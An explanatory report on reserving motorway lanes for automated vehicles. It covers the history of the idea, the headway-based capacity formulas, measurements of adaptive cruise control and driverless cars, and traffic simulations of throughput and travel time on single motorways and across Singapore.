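# Dedicated lanes for automated vehicles: safety, throughput, and the problem of roads with few lanes

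## What is a dedicated lane for automated vehicles, and where did the idea come from?

A dedicated lane for automated vehicles is a traffic lane, nearly always on a motorway, that only automated vehicles may use. An automated vehicle (AV) does some or all of the driving itself, so the term covers anything from a family car that keeps its own distance on the motorway to a car that needs no driver. Supporters expect these lanes to carry more traffic, because automated vehicles could follow one another more closely than human drivers do, and to reduce crashes by keeping automated vehicles apart from human drivers. Few busy motorways have a lane to spare and building another is expensive, so in most proposals the road authority converts an existing lane. In the early years, most of the drivers who use that lane now will not own a vehicle that may enter it.

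A dedicated lane is also called a reserved lane. *Design and operation of dedicated lanes for connected and automated vehicles* (Razmi Rad, Farah and colleagues, 2020) defines the term more narrowly, as one of the existing lanes of a motorway, which excludes newly built lanes. In a priority lane, automated vehicles have preference but other vehicles may still drive.

### Other restricted lanes

The Tolling and Pricing Program of the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) traces American lanes that exclude some traffic back to the busways of the late 1960s, which authorities opened to carpools after the oil shocks of the early 1970s. Such lanes are now collectively called "managed lanes". FHWA's primer *Managed Lanes* sorts them by how the operator controls demand: through prices, rules about which vehicles may enter, or limits on where they can enter. Many lanes combine these methods. Houston's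 QuickRide, for example, let cars with two people use a carpool lane for a flat $2 at hours when it otherwise required three.

| Lane | Who may drive in it |
|---|---|
| General-purpose lane | All traffic |
| Carpool lane (high-occupancy vehicle, HOV) | Vehicles carrying a minimum number of people, usually two or three |
| Toll lane | Anyone who pays |
| High-occupancy toll (HOT) lane | Carpools free or at a discount, others for a toll |
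| Bus lane | Buses, sometimes taxis |
| AV priority lane | Automated vehicles with preference, others as well |
| Dedicated AV lane | Automated vehicles only |

A dedicated AV lane most resembles a bus lane, since both admit vehicles by type. Carpool and toll lanes are open to any car whose driver finds a passenger or pays the toll, but an AV lane requires the driver to own or hire a particular kind of vehicle, a difference that matters politically. The operator of an AV lane also has less room to adjust. A lane with a strict vehicle rule fills only as fast as people buy the vehicles, while the operator of a toll lane can lower the price when it runs half empty. FHWA's primer identifies pricing as the only one of the three tools that had worked in practice for managing traffic in real time.

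Dedicated lanes for automated vehicles take much the same physical forms as existing preferential and managed lanes. FHWA's *Preferential and Managed Lane Signs* (2023), a chapter of the federal signing manual, distinguishes lanes separated by a barrier, by a painted buffer or only by a line. Some let drivers enter and leave anywhere, others only at marked points, and the restriction may apply all day or only at peak hours.

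### Headway, capacity and automation levels

Headway is the time in seconds between one vehicle and the next passing the same point. Capacity is the largest flow a lane or road can carry, in vehicles per hour, and throughput is the flow it does carry. Since an hour has 3,600 seconds, the capacity of a lane is 3,600 divided by the average headway. Ivanchev, Knoll and colleagues (2017), in *Potentials and Implications of Dedicated Highway Lanes for Autonomous Vehicles*, assume a headway of 1.8 seconds for human drivers and 1 second for automated vehicles. These headways give a capacity of 2,000 vehicles per hour for a lane of human drivers and 3,600 for a lane of automated vehicles.

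The AV share is the percentage of vehicles in the traffic that are automated; the literature usually calls it the "market penetration rate". If *p* is that share, written as a fraction, Ivanchev and colleagues put the capacity *C* of a mixed lane at

*C* = 3,600 / (1.0 × *p* + 1.8 × (1 − *p*))

With these headways, an AV share of 20% gives about 2,200 vehicles per hour, a gain of only a tenth, and a share of 50% gives about 2,570. Most of the gain occurs only when nearly all vehicles are automated. The idea of putting automated vehicles in one lane comes from this calculation, because their share there is 100% from the first day.

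How closely a vehicle can follow another depends on the information it has about the traffic ahead. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a set distance using the vehicle's own sensors, typically radar, so it reacts only after they detect the car in front slowing. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds data that the vehicles ahead transmit by radio, so a following car can begin to brake at almost the same moment as the one in front. An automated vehicle that exchanges data with other vehicles or with roadside equipment is called a connected and automated vehicle (CAV). A string of CAVs following one another at short headways is called a platoon.

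SAE International, an engineering body that sets vehicle standards, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0, the human does all the driving. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed, so a car with only ACC or CACC is Level 1. A Level 2 system controls both while the driver keeps watching the road. A Level 3 system does all the driving, but a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system does not need a person to take over, but it works only within set conditions, such as certain roads or weather. Level 5 has no such limits. Devices that only warn the driver fall outside the scale, according to SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

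A car's automation level describes who is driving but does not determine its headway. A Level 1 car with CACC could well follow more closely than a Level 4 car with no link to its neighbours. It therefore matters how each study defines an automated vehicle. Ivanchev and colleagues model only the shorter headway. The National Cooperative Highway Research Program (NCHRP), which does research for American state transport departments, assumed Level 2 cars in its 2018 simulation study, *Dedicating Lanes for Priority or Exclusive Use by Connected and Automated Vehicles*. Those cars drove themselves in a cooperative following mode in the dedicated lane, and their human drivers took over everywhere else. NCHRP also points to a benefit that has little to do with capacity, which is that a system of limited ability can work in a lane with clear markings and free-flowing traffic.

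Lane counts in this report are per direction, so a three-lane motorway has three lanes each way. An American driver might call the same road a six-lane highway.

### The Automated Highway System

The idea is decades older than the cars that could use such a lane. General Motors (GM) showed "driverless" cars at the New York World's Fair of 1939, and in the 1950s its engineers tested cars with radio-controlled steering and speed. The appeal then was comfort, since the driver could read the newspaper over coffee. In the 1960s, engineers came to see automation as a way to cure congestion. In the late 1970s, GM used federal funding, which ended in 1980, to look for the best design for a fully automated highway. This early history comes from the Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), an independent committee's review, which is also the best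 account of what followed.

In 1991 Congress passed the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act, which instructed the Secretary of Transportation to develop a prototype of an automated highway and its vehicles, with a first automated road or test track in operation by 1997. The act authorised $650 million for intelligent transport research of every kind, and the automated highway received roughly a tenth of the department's budget for that research. Smithsonian magazine's *The National Automated Highway System That Almost Was* mistakenly gives the full $650 million as the automated highway's funding. In October 1994 a consortium of nine organisations began work, led by GM. The other members were Delco Electronics, Hughes Electronics, Lockheed Martin, the engineering firms Bechtel and Parsons Brinckerhoff, Carnegie Mellon University, the California Department of Transportation and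 a research programme at the University of California, Berkeley. They had seven years to choose one preferred system for the country. *Government Technology* reported that the public was to be using automated highways by 2020.

The demonstration Congress had requested took place in August 1997 on 7.6 miles (12 km) of carpool lanes on Interstate 15 near San Diego, separated from other traffic by concrete barriers. Eight Buick LeSabres drove in single file as a platoon, steering by several thousand magnets set into the middle of the lanes. Together they sped up, slowed, passed other vehicles and stopped for obstacles. Carnegie Mellon and the Houston transit authority ran cars and buses that relied on their own sensors instead. Members of the public could ride along, and Jim Rillings of the consortium told The Independent that the ride was exciting for about fifteen seconds, "then it gets really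 dull". The Transportation Research Board's committee observed that the organisers had designed the event more to display the technology than to assess it, and a handful of cars on a closed lane cannot show how such a lane affects traffic on a whole motorway.

The consortium estimated capacity with computer models, and the results explain why dedicated lanes became central. The consortium assumed that a lane of human drivers could carry 2,200 vehicles per hour. Platoons on a dedicated lane reached between 2,300 and 11,000, depending mostly on their length. Automated vehicles driving individually on a dedicated lane reached between 1,500 and 5,000, while those sharing lanes with human drivers increased capacity little. The figure of 11,000 needs some caution because it implies an average headway of a third of a second. The models also left out trucks and any entrances or exits between the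 two ends of the road. The committee thought that the consortium tended to stress whatever favoured early deployment.

The potential safety benefit was limited because planners mostly had urban motorways in mind, where the congestion was. Urban Interstates carried nearly 15% of American motor traffic but accounted for only 5% of fatal crashes. Even a system that prevented every crash there would not have prevented most road deaths unless it also drew traffic away from more dangerous roads.

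The consortium had arrived at a system whose gains depended on dedicated lanes, but many state and local transport officials doubted that they could pay for facilities that only automated vehicles would use, or defend them politically. The reviewers also asked whether dedicating lanes would be feasible if many motorists could not afford the vehicles. The consortium's own models showed little promise for mixed traffic, but it was reluctant to drop mixed traffic from its list of candidates because that option required no new lanes.

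The programme also ended for reasons other than lanes. Late in 1996 the Department of Transportation had begun to turn towards devices that could reach the market sooner, such as collision warnings, and a gap in federal funding sped up the change. In December 1997 it announced that it would withdraw all support by the end of September 1998. The committee agreed with the decision. It found that seven years was too short for a choice of this size, and that the consortium had been told both to promote automated highways and to judge them impartially. The consortium also had to decide by consensus, which made it slow to respond to changes in its results or budget.

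### The return of the idea

When researchers returned to dedicated lanes in the 2010s, most studied a more modest change, in which a road authority reserves one existing lane. Razmi Rad and colleagues point out that the layouts of the 1990s needed at least four lanes, because they put a transition lane between the automated lane and the ordinary ones. Reserving an existing lane has become easier to imagine because cars with Level 1 and Level 2 systems are already on ordinary roads and do not need magnets in the pavement. A change of markings and rules might be enough.

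The motive has also shifted somewhat. The NCHRP study treats a dedicated lane partly as an incentive that might persuade people to buy connected and automated vehicles sooner. On this view, faster adoption justifies leaving the lane underused at first. The argument has some merit, but other drivers would in effect subsidize the buyers through longer journeys.

Ivanchev and colleagues simulated the morning rush hour in Singapore, with 309,000 drivers and one lane on every expressway reserved for automated vehicles. Travel time fell by about 25% for automated vehicles but rose by about 7% for everyone else, and some traffic moved from the expressways to smaller roads. The average journey over all drivers was no shorter than without the reserved lane. The model also leaves out the delays that vehicles cause when they change lanes to enter or leave the reserved lane, which favours the reserved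 lane.

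## How could a reserved lane carry more traffic?

A lane reserved for automated vehicles can carry more traffic than an ordinary lane only if its vehicles follow one another more closely. The case for the reserved lane depends on how much automated vehicles would shorten the average headway, and on whether they need their own lane to do it.

### Why gains come late in mixed traffic

The formula that Ivanchev and colleagues used for Singapore gives an automated vehicle the same short headway whatever is in front of it. That is too generous for cars that rely on radio data from the vehicle ahead, since an ordinary car transmits nothing. Suppose instead that a connected automated vehicle keeps 0.9 seconds behind another one, that every other pair keeps 1.8 seconds, and that the vehicles come in random order. If the AV share is *p*, the chance that any given vehicle is automated is *p*, and so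 is the chance that the vehicle ahead of it is automated. A fraction *p*² of all pairs therefore keeps the short headway, and the average is

0.9*p*² + 1.8(1 − *p*²) = 1.8(1 − 0.5*p*²)

Dividing 3,600 by this average gives the capacity of the mixed lane:

*C* = 2,000 / (1 − 0.5*p*²)

When 30% of vehicles are automated, the lane carries 2,094 vehicles per hour, hardly more than the 2,000 it carries with none, because only 9% of pairs of successive vehicles consist of two automated ones. At 50% it carries 2,286, and at 100% it carries 4,000. Half of the total gain, a flow of 3,000, is reached only when about 82% of vehicles are automated.

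Vehicles may not travel in random order. *Unveiling traffic capacity in the mixed HV and CAV environment* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures order by clustering intensity, *E*, the fraction of connected automated vehicles that travel directly behind another one. With the headways above, capacity is 2,000 / (1 − 0.5*pE*). In random order, *E* equals *p*. If all the automated vehicles drive in one block, *E* is 1.

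| AV share | Spread out as far as possible | Random order | All in one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 2,010 | 2,105 |
| 30% | 2,000 | 2,094 | 2,353 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 2,286 | 2,667 |
| 70% | 2,500 | 2,649 | 3,077 |
| 90% | 3,333 | 3,361 | 3,636 |
| 100% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

When automated vehicles make up 30% of traffic, grouping them almost quadruples the gain, from 94 extra vehicles per hour to 353. If automated and ordinary cars alternate, there is no gain even at a share of 50%, because no automated vehicle follows another. A reserved lane groups them most thoroughly, since every vehicle in it follows another automated vehicle.

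### When separation adds nothing or does harm

Grouping does not always help. Hussain, Ghiasi and Li (2016), in *Freeway Lane Management Approach in Mixed Traffic Environment with Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote the average headway for random order in a general form, with a separate value for each of the four possible pairs:

*h* = *p*² × AA + *p*(1 − *p*) × (AH + HA) + (1 − *p*)² × HH

In each pair of letters, the first is the following vehicle and the second is the vehicle ahead, with A for automated and H for human-driven, so AH is the headway of an automated vehicle behind a human driver. Each regrouping that brings automated vehicles together replaces one AH pair and one HA pair with one AA pair and one HH pair. Grouping therefore raises capacity only if AA + HH is smaller than AH + HA. In the example above, the sums are 2.7 and 3.6 seconds, so each regrouping saves 0.9 seconds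 of lane time.

Sorting vehicles into lanes does not change a road's total capacity if an automated vehicle keeps one second behind any vehicle and a human driver keeps 1.8 seconds, as in the formula of Ivanchev and colleagues. The reserved lane gains short headways, but the other lanes lose exactly as many. By this arithmetic, a reserved lane adds capacity to a road only if automated vehicles can do something behind each other that they cannot do behind a human driver, and the obvious candidate is exchanging data.

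If AA + HH is the larger sum, strict separation lowers capacity. Suppose that automated vehicles keep 1.8 seconds behind everyone, and that people keep 1.8 seconds behind another person but 1.5 behind an automated car, because they trust it to brake gently. If the two alternate in a lane, the average headway is 1.65 seconds and the lane carries about 2,180 vehicles per hour, compared with 2,000 in each separate lane.

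The evidence on whether people follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones is mixed. *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) compared 274 cases of a person driving behind an automated car from the robotaxi company Waymo with 1,032 of a person driving behind another person, and found no significant difference in headway. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports that three other studies, one of them also using Waymo data, did find shorter headways behind automated cars.

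Separation can also waste capacity because a road authority can reserve only whole lanes, and the AV share of traffic may not match a whole number of lanes. This matters most on roads with few lanes.

The headway between an automated and an ordinary car also affects capacity. Hussain and colleagues set the headway between two automated cars at 0.45 seconds in both their conservative and neutral scenarios. Mixed pairs keep 1.8 seconds in the conservative scenario and 1.2 seconds in the neutral one. At an AV share of 50%, the formula gives about 2,460 vehicles per hour in the first and about 3,100 in the second. A road therefore gains less from separating automated vehicles when they can share a lane with human drivers at shorter headways.

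### Platoons and cut-ins

Vehicles keep the short headway only inside a platoon. *Developing Highway Capacity Manual Capacity Adjustment Factors for Connected and Automated Traffic* (Adebisi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how platoons form in its simulation. A connected automated vehicle drives at its chosen speed until it is within about two seconds of the vehicle ahead. If a person is driving that vehicle, the follower uses ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC). If the vehicle ahead is also connected, the two exchange their speed, position and platoon size, and the follower joins the platoon if it has fewer than ten members. Otherwise, the follower stays 1.5 seconds behind and leads a new platoon.

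Adebisi and colleagues tried gaps of 0.6 seconds and 1.1 seconds between cars in a platoon, as well as a mixture from an earlier test in which drivers chose their own setting. Those drivers spent 57% of their following time at 0.6 seconds and only 12% at 1.1 seconds, and their average was about 0.7. These gaps are measured from the rear bumper of one car to the front bumper of the next. A headway also includes the time a car takes to travel its own length, about 0.15 seconds at 75 mph (120 km/h), so the drivers' average gap amounts to a headway of roughly 0.85 seconds, close to the 0.9 in the formula.

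The limit of ten vehicles is a compromise. Other drivers struggle to merge across a long platoon, and the radio link between its first and last vehicles becomes unreliable. Short platoons waste road because each leader keeps a longer gap ahead. If every tenth vehicle in the 4,000-vehicle lane keeps 1.8 seconds instead of 0.9, capacity falls to about 3,640. With platoons of five it falls to about 3,330. Researchers at California PATH, the Berkeley programme that took part in the 1997 demonstration, tried limits from 5 to 25 vehicles near motorway entrances and exits. They found 10 to 15 best and recommended 10, to make a breakdown in traffic flow less likely when many vehicles join the motorway.

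A human driver who cuts into a platoon takes up more lane time than one in ordinary traffic. Before the cut-in, two automated vehicles are 0.9 seconds apart. Afterwards there are two headways of 1.8 seconds, one on each side of the human-driven car, so that car has added 2.7 seconds of lane time, 50% more than it needs in ordinary traffic. The vehicle behind it has to slow down to open a gap, and so do those following.

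In 2019 Knoop and colleagues drove a row of seven cars with adaptive cruise control (ACC) and lane-centring systems for almost 500 km on public roads. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025) report in their review, *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, that other drivers changed lanes so aggressively that the row was difficult to hold together.

People may also cut in more closely in front of automated cars. Alhuraish and colleagues extracted 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo cars from the company's published recordings and compared them with 3,172 in front of human drivers. The median gap was 7.6 metres in front of the Waymo cars and 9.6 metres in front of people, and it was still shorter among cars at similar speeds. Over the next two seconds the Waymo cars slowed by 2.4 km/h and the human drivers by 1.4 km/h. The closest cut-ins, under five metres, were rarer in front of the Waymo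 cars, however. Some drivers may be taking advantage of a car that always gives way, and others may have learned that it brakes smoothly.

A reserved lane protects platoons from cut-ins as long as human drivers stay out of it. Razmi Rad and colleagues point out that it also makes platoons easier to form, because a connected car in ordinary traffic rarely finds another to follow when the AV share is low. According to *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021), concentrating these vehicles in one lane also narrows the spread of headways and makes the loss of radio messages less likely.

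### The headway assumption

All these capacity figures depend on the headway between automated vehicles, and researchers have assumed very different ones. Hussain and colleagues used 0.3 seconds in their most optimistic scenario, which gives a lane 12,000 vehicles per hour. At 108 km/h a car covers nine metres in 0.3 seconds, so cars 4.5 metres long would be only 4.5 metres apart. Hussain and colleagues also used 0.45 seconds, which gives 8,000 vehicles per hour, while Ivanchev and colleagues assumed one second, which gives 3,600.

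Li and colleagues note that neither researchers nor industry agree on the right values, and that different values can lead to opposite conclusions. In *A mixed traffic capacity analysis and lane management model* (2017), Ghiasi, Hussain and colleagues derived the conditions under which capacity rises or falls as the AV share grows, and warned other researchers not to assume an increase.

### Measurements of adaptive cruise control

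Many drivers already use ACC, with discouraging results. The international standard for ACC recommends time gaps between 0.8 and 2.2 seconds, according to Korbmacher and colleagues, and human drivers typically keep 1 to 2. ACC therefore allows shorter gaps than most people keep, but drivers do not seem to use it that way. Viti and colleagues followed 20 Volkswagen Passats for six months and found a longer average headway with ACC on. In 2017 Schakel and colleagues studied eight drivers in four car models and also found longer headways with ACC in dense traffic, where capacity matters.

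A fast, dense lane also needs string stability, meaning that a small disturbance, such as one driver briefly braking, does not grow as it passes back along a line of cars. Otherwise, cars further back have to brake harder, and eventually the traffic stops and starts. In the simplest model that Korbmacher and colleagues analyse, each car adjusts its speed to the distance in front of it over a certain response time, and the line is stable only if the time gap is at least twice that response time. A gap of 0.7 seconds would require a response within 0.35 seconds. Controllers that also react to the speed of the car ahead can keep the line stable at shorter gaps than this rule allows. Even so, tests at the AstaZero track in Sweden measured reaction times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds in production cars with adaptive cruise control.

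In 2020, Gunter and colleagues tested seven production cars over more than 1,200 miles (1,900 km) of following with adaptive cruise control (ACC), and every car was unstable at every setting. In a line of eight vehicles, a 6 mph (10 km/h) drop in speed grew to 19 mph (31 km/h), and the last car slowed below the minimum speed at which its ACC worked. A test of ten cars in Hungary the following year confirmed the instability.

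Longer gaps help keep traffic stable. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) covers 2019 track tests in Sweden and Hungary in which disturbances grew less at the maximum time-gap setting than at the minimum, even in the same model of car. In the same data, human drivers damped disturbances in 87.5% of cases. That figure may overstate how well people damp disturbances, since in other experiments they have created jams on a circular track with no obstacle. In one such experiment with 21 cars, a single car using ACC at a long time gap smoothed the traffic. But it did so by leaving more room, and a reserved lane needs shorter gaps to carry more vehicles.

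Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) could avoid this trade-off, because a car that receives data from the vehicles ahead can respond sooner. Korbmacher and colleagues consider it the most effective solution in theory but are unsure that it will spread widely soon. They recommend better control software for cars without a data link. On this evidence, most of the extra capacity would come from the link rather than from automation. American road agencies seem to agree. The highway capacity research they jointly funded through the Transportation Pooled Fund covered only vehicles that are both connected and automated, because the agencies did not expect either feature alone to change capacity much.

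### Measurements of driverless vehicles

Driverless cars have so far followed other vehicles cautiously. Hu and colleagues analysed recordings of Waymo's Level 4 cars in San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, including 196 cases of a Waymo car following a human driver. From fitted curves, they estimated a median headway of about 3.5 seconds for the Waymo cars and about 2.7 for people. The Waymo cars kept the longer headway in every speed range up to 74 km/h and took longer to respond to the car ahead, but they less often amplified its changes in speed (string instability). The researchers concluded that the Waymo cars traded traffic flow for safety.

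The ratio may well differ on motorways, because only 3.5% of the recordings came from freeways and the difference shrank as speed rose. If it held on a busy motorway where human drivers kept headways of 1.8 seconds, the automated cars would keep about 2.3 seconds, and a lane of them would carry only about 1,500 vehicles per hour. The recordings also include no case of one Waymo car following another, the only kind of pair that a reserved lane would contain.

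Autoware, an open-source driving system, keeps extremely long gaps. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that it never collided in 120 runs behind another vehicle, but its median headway while cruising was 8.5 seconds. A lane of cars with that headway would carry about 420 vehicles per hour. Developers have a good reason to set long gaps, because they are held responsible for their own cars' crashes but not for the congestion behind them.

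More recent evidence is more favourable at motorway speeds. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, fitted a standard car-following model to many recorded trajectories and used it to simulate traffic. Automated vehicles kept longer headways than human drivers at low speed but shorter ones at medium and high speed, which raised capacity. In most conditions, however, they were more likely than human drivers to amplify slow disturbances. When automated vehicles drove in clusters, this amplification accumulated from one vehicle to the next, flow fell more sharply once traffic became too dense, and waves of slow traffic persisted. In congestion, fully automated traffic had the lowest flow of any mixture. A reserved lane creates such clusters, so it might carry more than an ordinary lane while traffic moves well and less once traffic breaks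 down.

If automated vehicles keep longer gaps than people at all speeds, a reserved lane has a lower capacity than the lane it replaces, and separating them from other traffic cannot recover the loss. The lane might still be worthwhile for safety. A road authority that wants to increase throughput would have to admit vehicles based on how short a headway they can hold, rather than on whether they are automated. In practice, this probably means requiring a working data link.

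### Figures that road agencies use

The numbers in official planning guidance are far more modest than a doubling. TxDOT's *Traffic and Safety Analysis Procedures Manual* (2024), the guide of the Texas Department of Transportation, puts the capacity of a motorway lane at 2,400 vehicles per hour today and at up to 3,200 if all vehicles are connected and automated. The gain is a third, and the average headway falls from 1.5 seconds to about 1.1. For the years in between, Texas planners use factors from the *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American reference. Multiplied out, these give the following capacities for lanes that carry 2,400, 2,100 or 1,800 vehicles per hour with human drivers:

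| Share of connected automated vehicles | 2,400 lane | 2,100 lane | 1,800 lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,450 | 2,140 | 2,070 |
| 40% | 2,570 | 2,310 | 2,290 |
| 60% | 2,710 | 2,630 | 2,520 |
| 80% | 2,930 | 2,880 | 2,880 |
| 100% | 3,190 | 3,190 | 3,200 |

All three lanes reach about the same capacity when every vehicle is automated, because human driving no longer affects it. The gain is therefore largest where people now leave long gaps, for example because the lane is narrow or has no shoulder. TxDOT reasons that neither condition affects an automated driving system. In the 2,400 lane, as in the formula for random order, most of the gain comes only once a large share of vehicles is automated. With headways of 1.1 and 1.5 seconds, that formula gives a gain of 4% when 40% of vehicles are automated and 10% when 60% are, while the manual's factors give 7% and 13%. Adebisi and colleagues,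 who developed similar factors by simulation, found maximum gains of 35% to 40%, and also found gains where traffic merges and weaves.

On the Texas figures, a reserved lane could carry 3,200 vehicles per hour, 800 more than a full ordinary lane, but only if that many connected automated vehicles were there to use it. With fewer than 2,400 of them per hour, it would carry less than the full lane it replaced. TxDOT expects such vehicles to make up a substantial share of traffic only after 2050.

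## What do traffic simulations find about throughput and travel time?

Motorway vehicles slow each other down as they join, leave and change lanes, and drivers excluded from a reserved lane have to fit into the remaining lanes. An average headway does not capture all of these effects, so researchers use simulations. They have simulated reserved lanes on single motorways, on city streets and across a whole city, and their results differ a good deal.

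### How a simulation works

A microscopic simulation moves each vehicle along the road individually, in small time steps. Zhong, Lee and Zhao describe a typical one in *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. They modelled a 9.3 km motorway with four lanes and two interchanges in Vissim, a commercial program that many traffic engineers use, and recalculated every automated vehicle's acceleration ten times a second.

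A car-following rule determines that acceleration from the car's speed, the gap in front of it and the movement of the car ahead. For the automated cars, Zhong and colleagues used a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, which compares the actual gap with a desired gap *g*:

*g* = *s* + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

Here *s* is a minimum distance of one metre, *v* is the car's speed, *T* is the time gap the researchers choose, and Δ*v* is how fast the car is closing on the one ahead. The car's maximum acceleration *a* and its normal braking *b* are both 2 metres per second squared. At 105 km/h, or 29 metres per second, a time gap of 0.6 seconds gives a desired gap of 18.5 metres. If the car ahead is 4 metres per second slower, the last term adds another 29 metres, and the follower brakes. When the radio link fails, *T* rises to 1.2 seconds. Human drivers in the same simulation follow the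 Wiedemann model, with random variation and a time gap of 1.4 seconds.

Under MOBIL, a common rule for when vehicles change lanes, a car moves over if it could go faster in the new lane and the vehicle behind it there would not have to brake too hard. Mu, Avedisov and colleagues (2025) adapted MOBIL for connected cars in *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage*. A reserved lane is usually the one furthest from the ramps, so automated vehicles have to cross all the other lanes to reach it and again to leave. Some studies simulate these movements and others ignore them.

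The researchers then set the AV share and the demand, meaning how many vehicles per hour arrive at each entrance and where they leave. Zhong and colleagues sent 10,000 vehicles per hour into a road that could handle only 6,500 human-driven vehicles per hour. They ran each case five times because random variation makes every run slightly different.

### Results for single motorways

Zhong and colleagues simulated a four-lane road. With no reserved lane, it carried about 8,000 vehicles per hour at AV shares of 40% and 50%, and 9,600 at 70% and above. With one lane reserved, it carried more than the unreserved road starting at a 50% share, and reached 9,700 at 70%. With two lanes reserved, both were half empty at intermediate shares, and the road matched the throughput of the other layouts only at 70%.

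The highest flow in any single lane was 3,400 vehicles per hour, in the reserved lane at an AV share of 90%. But at that share the whole road carried about the same number of vehicles with or without a reserved lane, so the extra vehicles in that lane had only moved from the other lanes. The road was also carrying nearly all of the demand of 10,000 vehicles per hour, so no layout could have raised throughput much further. Zhong and colleagues did not simulate a reserved lane at AV shares below 30%, because earlier work had found it harmful there.

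Much of that earlier work appears in the review by Razmi Rad and colleagues. In 2006 van Arem and colleagues simulated a motorway that narrows from four lanes to three, the kind of place where jams begin. Cars with CACC kept 0.5 seconds behind another car in the same string, with 1.4 seconds between strings, and the researchers raised the AV share in steps of 20 percentage points. Below 40%, reserving a lane lowered speeds, made them more uneven and caused more shock waves, the waves of braking that travel backwards through traffic. Above 60%, speeds became more even, but only on the busy stretch before the road narrowed.

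Vander Laan and Sadabadi (2017) simulated two hours of weekday afternoon traffic on a four-lane motorway with one lane reserved. They tried three headways for the automated cars, and the best AV share differed for each:

| Headway between automated cars | AV share at which the road performed best |
|---|---|
| 0.7 seconds | 30% |
| 0.5 seconds | 40% |
| 0.3 seconds | 50% |

Performance fell sharply beyond the best share, most likely because the reserved lane filled up. A shorter headway lets the lane take more cars before it fills, which fits the order in the table. The model did not include merging or the friction between a fast lane and a slow one next to it, so the true peaks are probably lower than the simulated ones.

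Liu and colleagues (2018) used more realistic gaps, the same mixture from a field test of CACC that Adebisi and colleagues used. They also tested an alternative to the reserved lane, a radio device that broadcasts an ordinary car's movements so that a platoon can form behind a human driver. On a four-lane motorway without ramps, the two measures raised capacity by 8% to 23%, the reserved lane slightly more than the devices. Combining them added nothing, because most of the cars with devices were no longer needed to lead platoons. At bottlenecks where vehicles join and leave, the devices did better than the lane. This advantage matters more than the lane's slight advantage elsewhere, since congestion on real motorways mostly starts at such bottlenecks.

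The case for a dedicated lane is weaker still for cars with ordinary ACC. Nickkar and Lee (2019), in *Evaluation of Dedicated Lanes for Automated vehicles at Roundabouts*, cite simulations by van der Werf and colleagues in which ACC cars reduced shock waves when they were spread over all the lanes. Putting them all in one lane would remove that benefit from the other lanes. In the same work, a reserved lane raised capacity only when many cars had CACC.

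A simulation study from the University of Alabama, *Dedicated lanes for connected and automated vehicles*, models a three-lane motorway under 198 combinations of AV share, AV headway and demand, and compares the total delay of all vehicles with and without a reserved lane. The reserved lane began to reduce delay at an AV share between 34% and 37%, and this threshold varied little with headway or demand.

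Arithmetic may explain why the range is so narrow. If the three lanes carry equal traffic and one becomes reserved, drivers in the other two are no worse off once a third of all vehicles have moved into it. The headway in the reserved lane hardly matters at this point, because the lane only needs to carry its usual share of the traffic. By the same reasoning, the share needed on a four-lane road is 25%.

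### The Singapore network

A motorway simulation starts with a fixed number of vehicles at its entrances, but drivers who lose a lane can choose another road. Ivanchev and colleagues therefore simulated all of Singapore's roads and not only the expressways with the reserved lane, which make up 161 km of a 3,495 km network. They did not move individual cars through traffic. For each road, they calculated the travel time *t* from its length *l*, its speed when empty *v*, the flow *F* and the capacity *C*:

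*t* = (*l* / *v*) × (1 + *α* (*F* / *C*)^*β*)

With the commonly used values of 0.15 for *α* and 4 for *β*, a road takes 15% longer to drive at capacity than when empty, and 31% longer than when empty if traffic is a fifth above capacity. Ivanchev and colleagues fitted their own values for different classes of road, using satellite positioning records from 20,000 vehicles. They took the trips from a household travel survey and assigned routes so that no driver could save time by switching, a state traffic engineers call user equilibrium.

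Without automated vehicles, the average trip took 18.5 minutes. The 25% reduction for automated vehicles saves about four and a half minutes on such a trip, and the 7% increase for other drivers adds about a minute and a quarter. Because other drivers are far more numerous at first, the average trip would take nearly 4% longer if both percentages held when automated vehicles made up 10% of traffic.

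As the AV share grows, the reserved lane fills and loses its advantage. It is full when the automated vehicles in it take up as much lane time as the vehicles in each of the other lanes. If *p* is the AV share, *N* the number of unreserved lanes, and *A* and *H* the headways of automated vehicles and human drivers, this happens when *pA* = (1 − *p*)*H* / *N*, which gives

*p* = *H* / (*NA* + *H*)

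Singapore's roads have 3.14 lanes on average. With headways of 1 second for automated vehicles and 1.8 seconds for human-driven ones, the formula gives a saturation point of about 45% automated vehicles. In the simulation, the reserved lane filled when automated vehicles made up between 40% and 50% of traffic. Above that share, they were equally fast in any lane, and the reserved lane made almost no difference to travel times.

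The average trip became no shorter at any AV share, but the model almost guarantees this result because its automated vehicles keep the same headway behind every vehicle. The study is therefore weak evidence against reserving lanes for vehicles that need a data link to follow closely, though it is better evidence about where the traffic goes.

When half the vehicles were automated, the expressways carried more traffic than when none were, with or without a reserved lane, but the increase was almost three times as large with one. However, the expressways attracted so many automated vehicles that queues formed on the roads leading to them, where demand rose but throughput did not. The queues delayed everyone else on those roads, and the automated vehicles lost some of the time they saved in the reserved lane. A study of the expressways alone would have missed these delays.

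Human drivers, by contrast, left the narrowed expressways for other major roads at low AV shares, and as those slowed down, some moved on to minor roads. Demand on the expressways was therefore lower at first with the reserved lane than without it. Even after the lane had filled and travel times had evened out, drivers were using a different mix of routes. Some of the added congestion from a reserved lane may therefore occur on city streets that the motorway authority does not manage.

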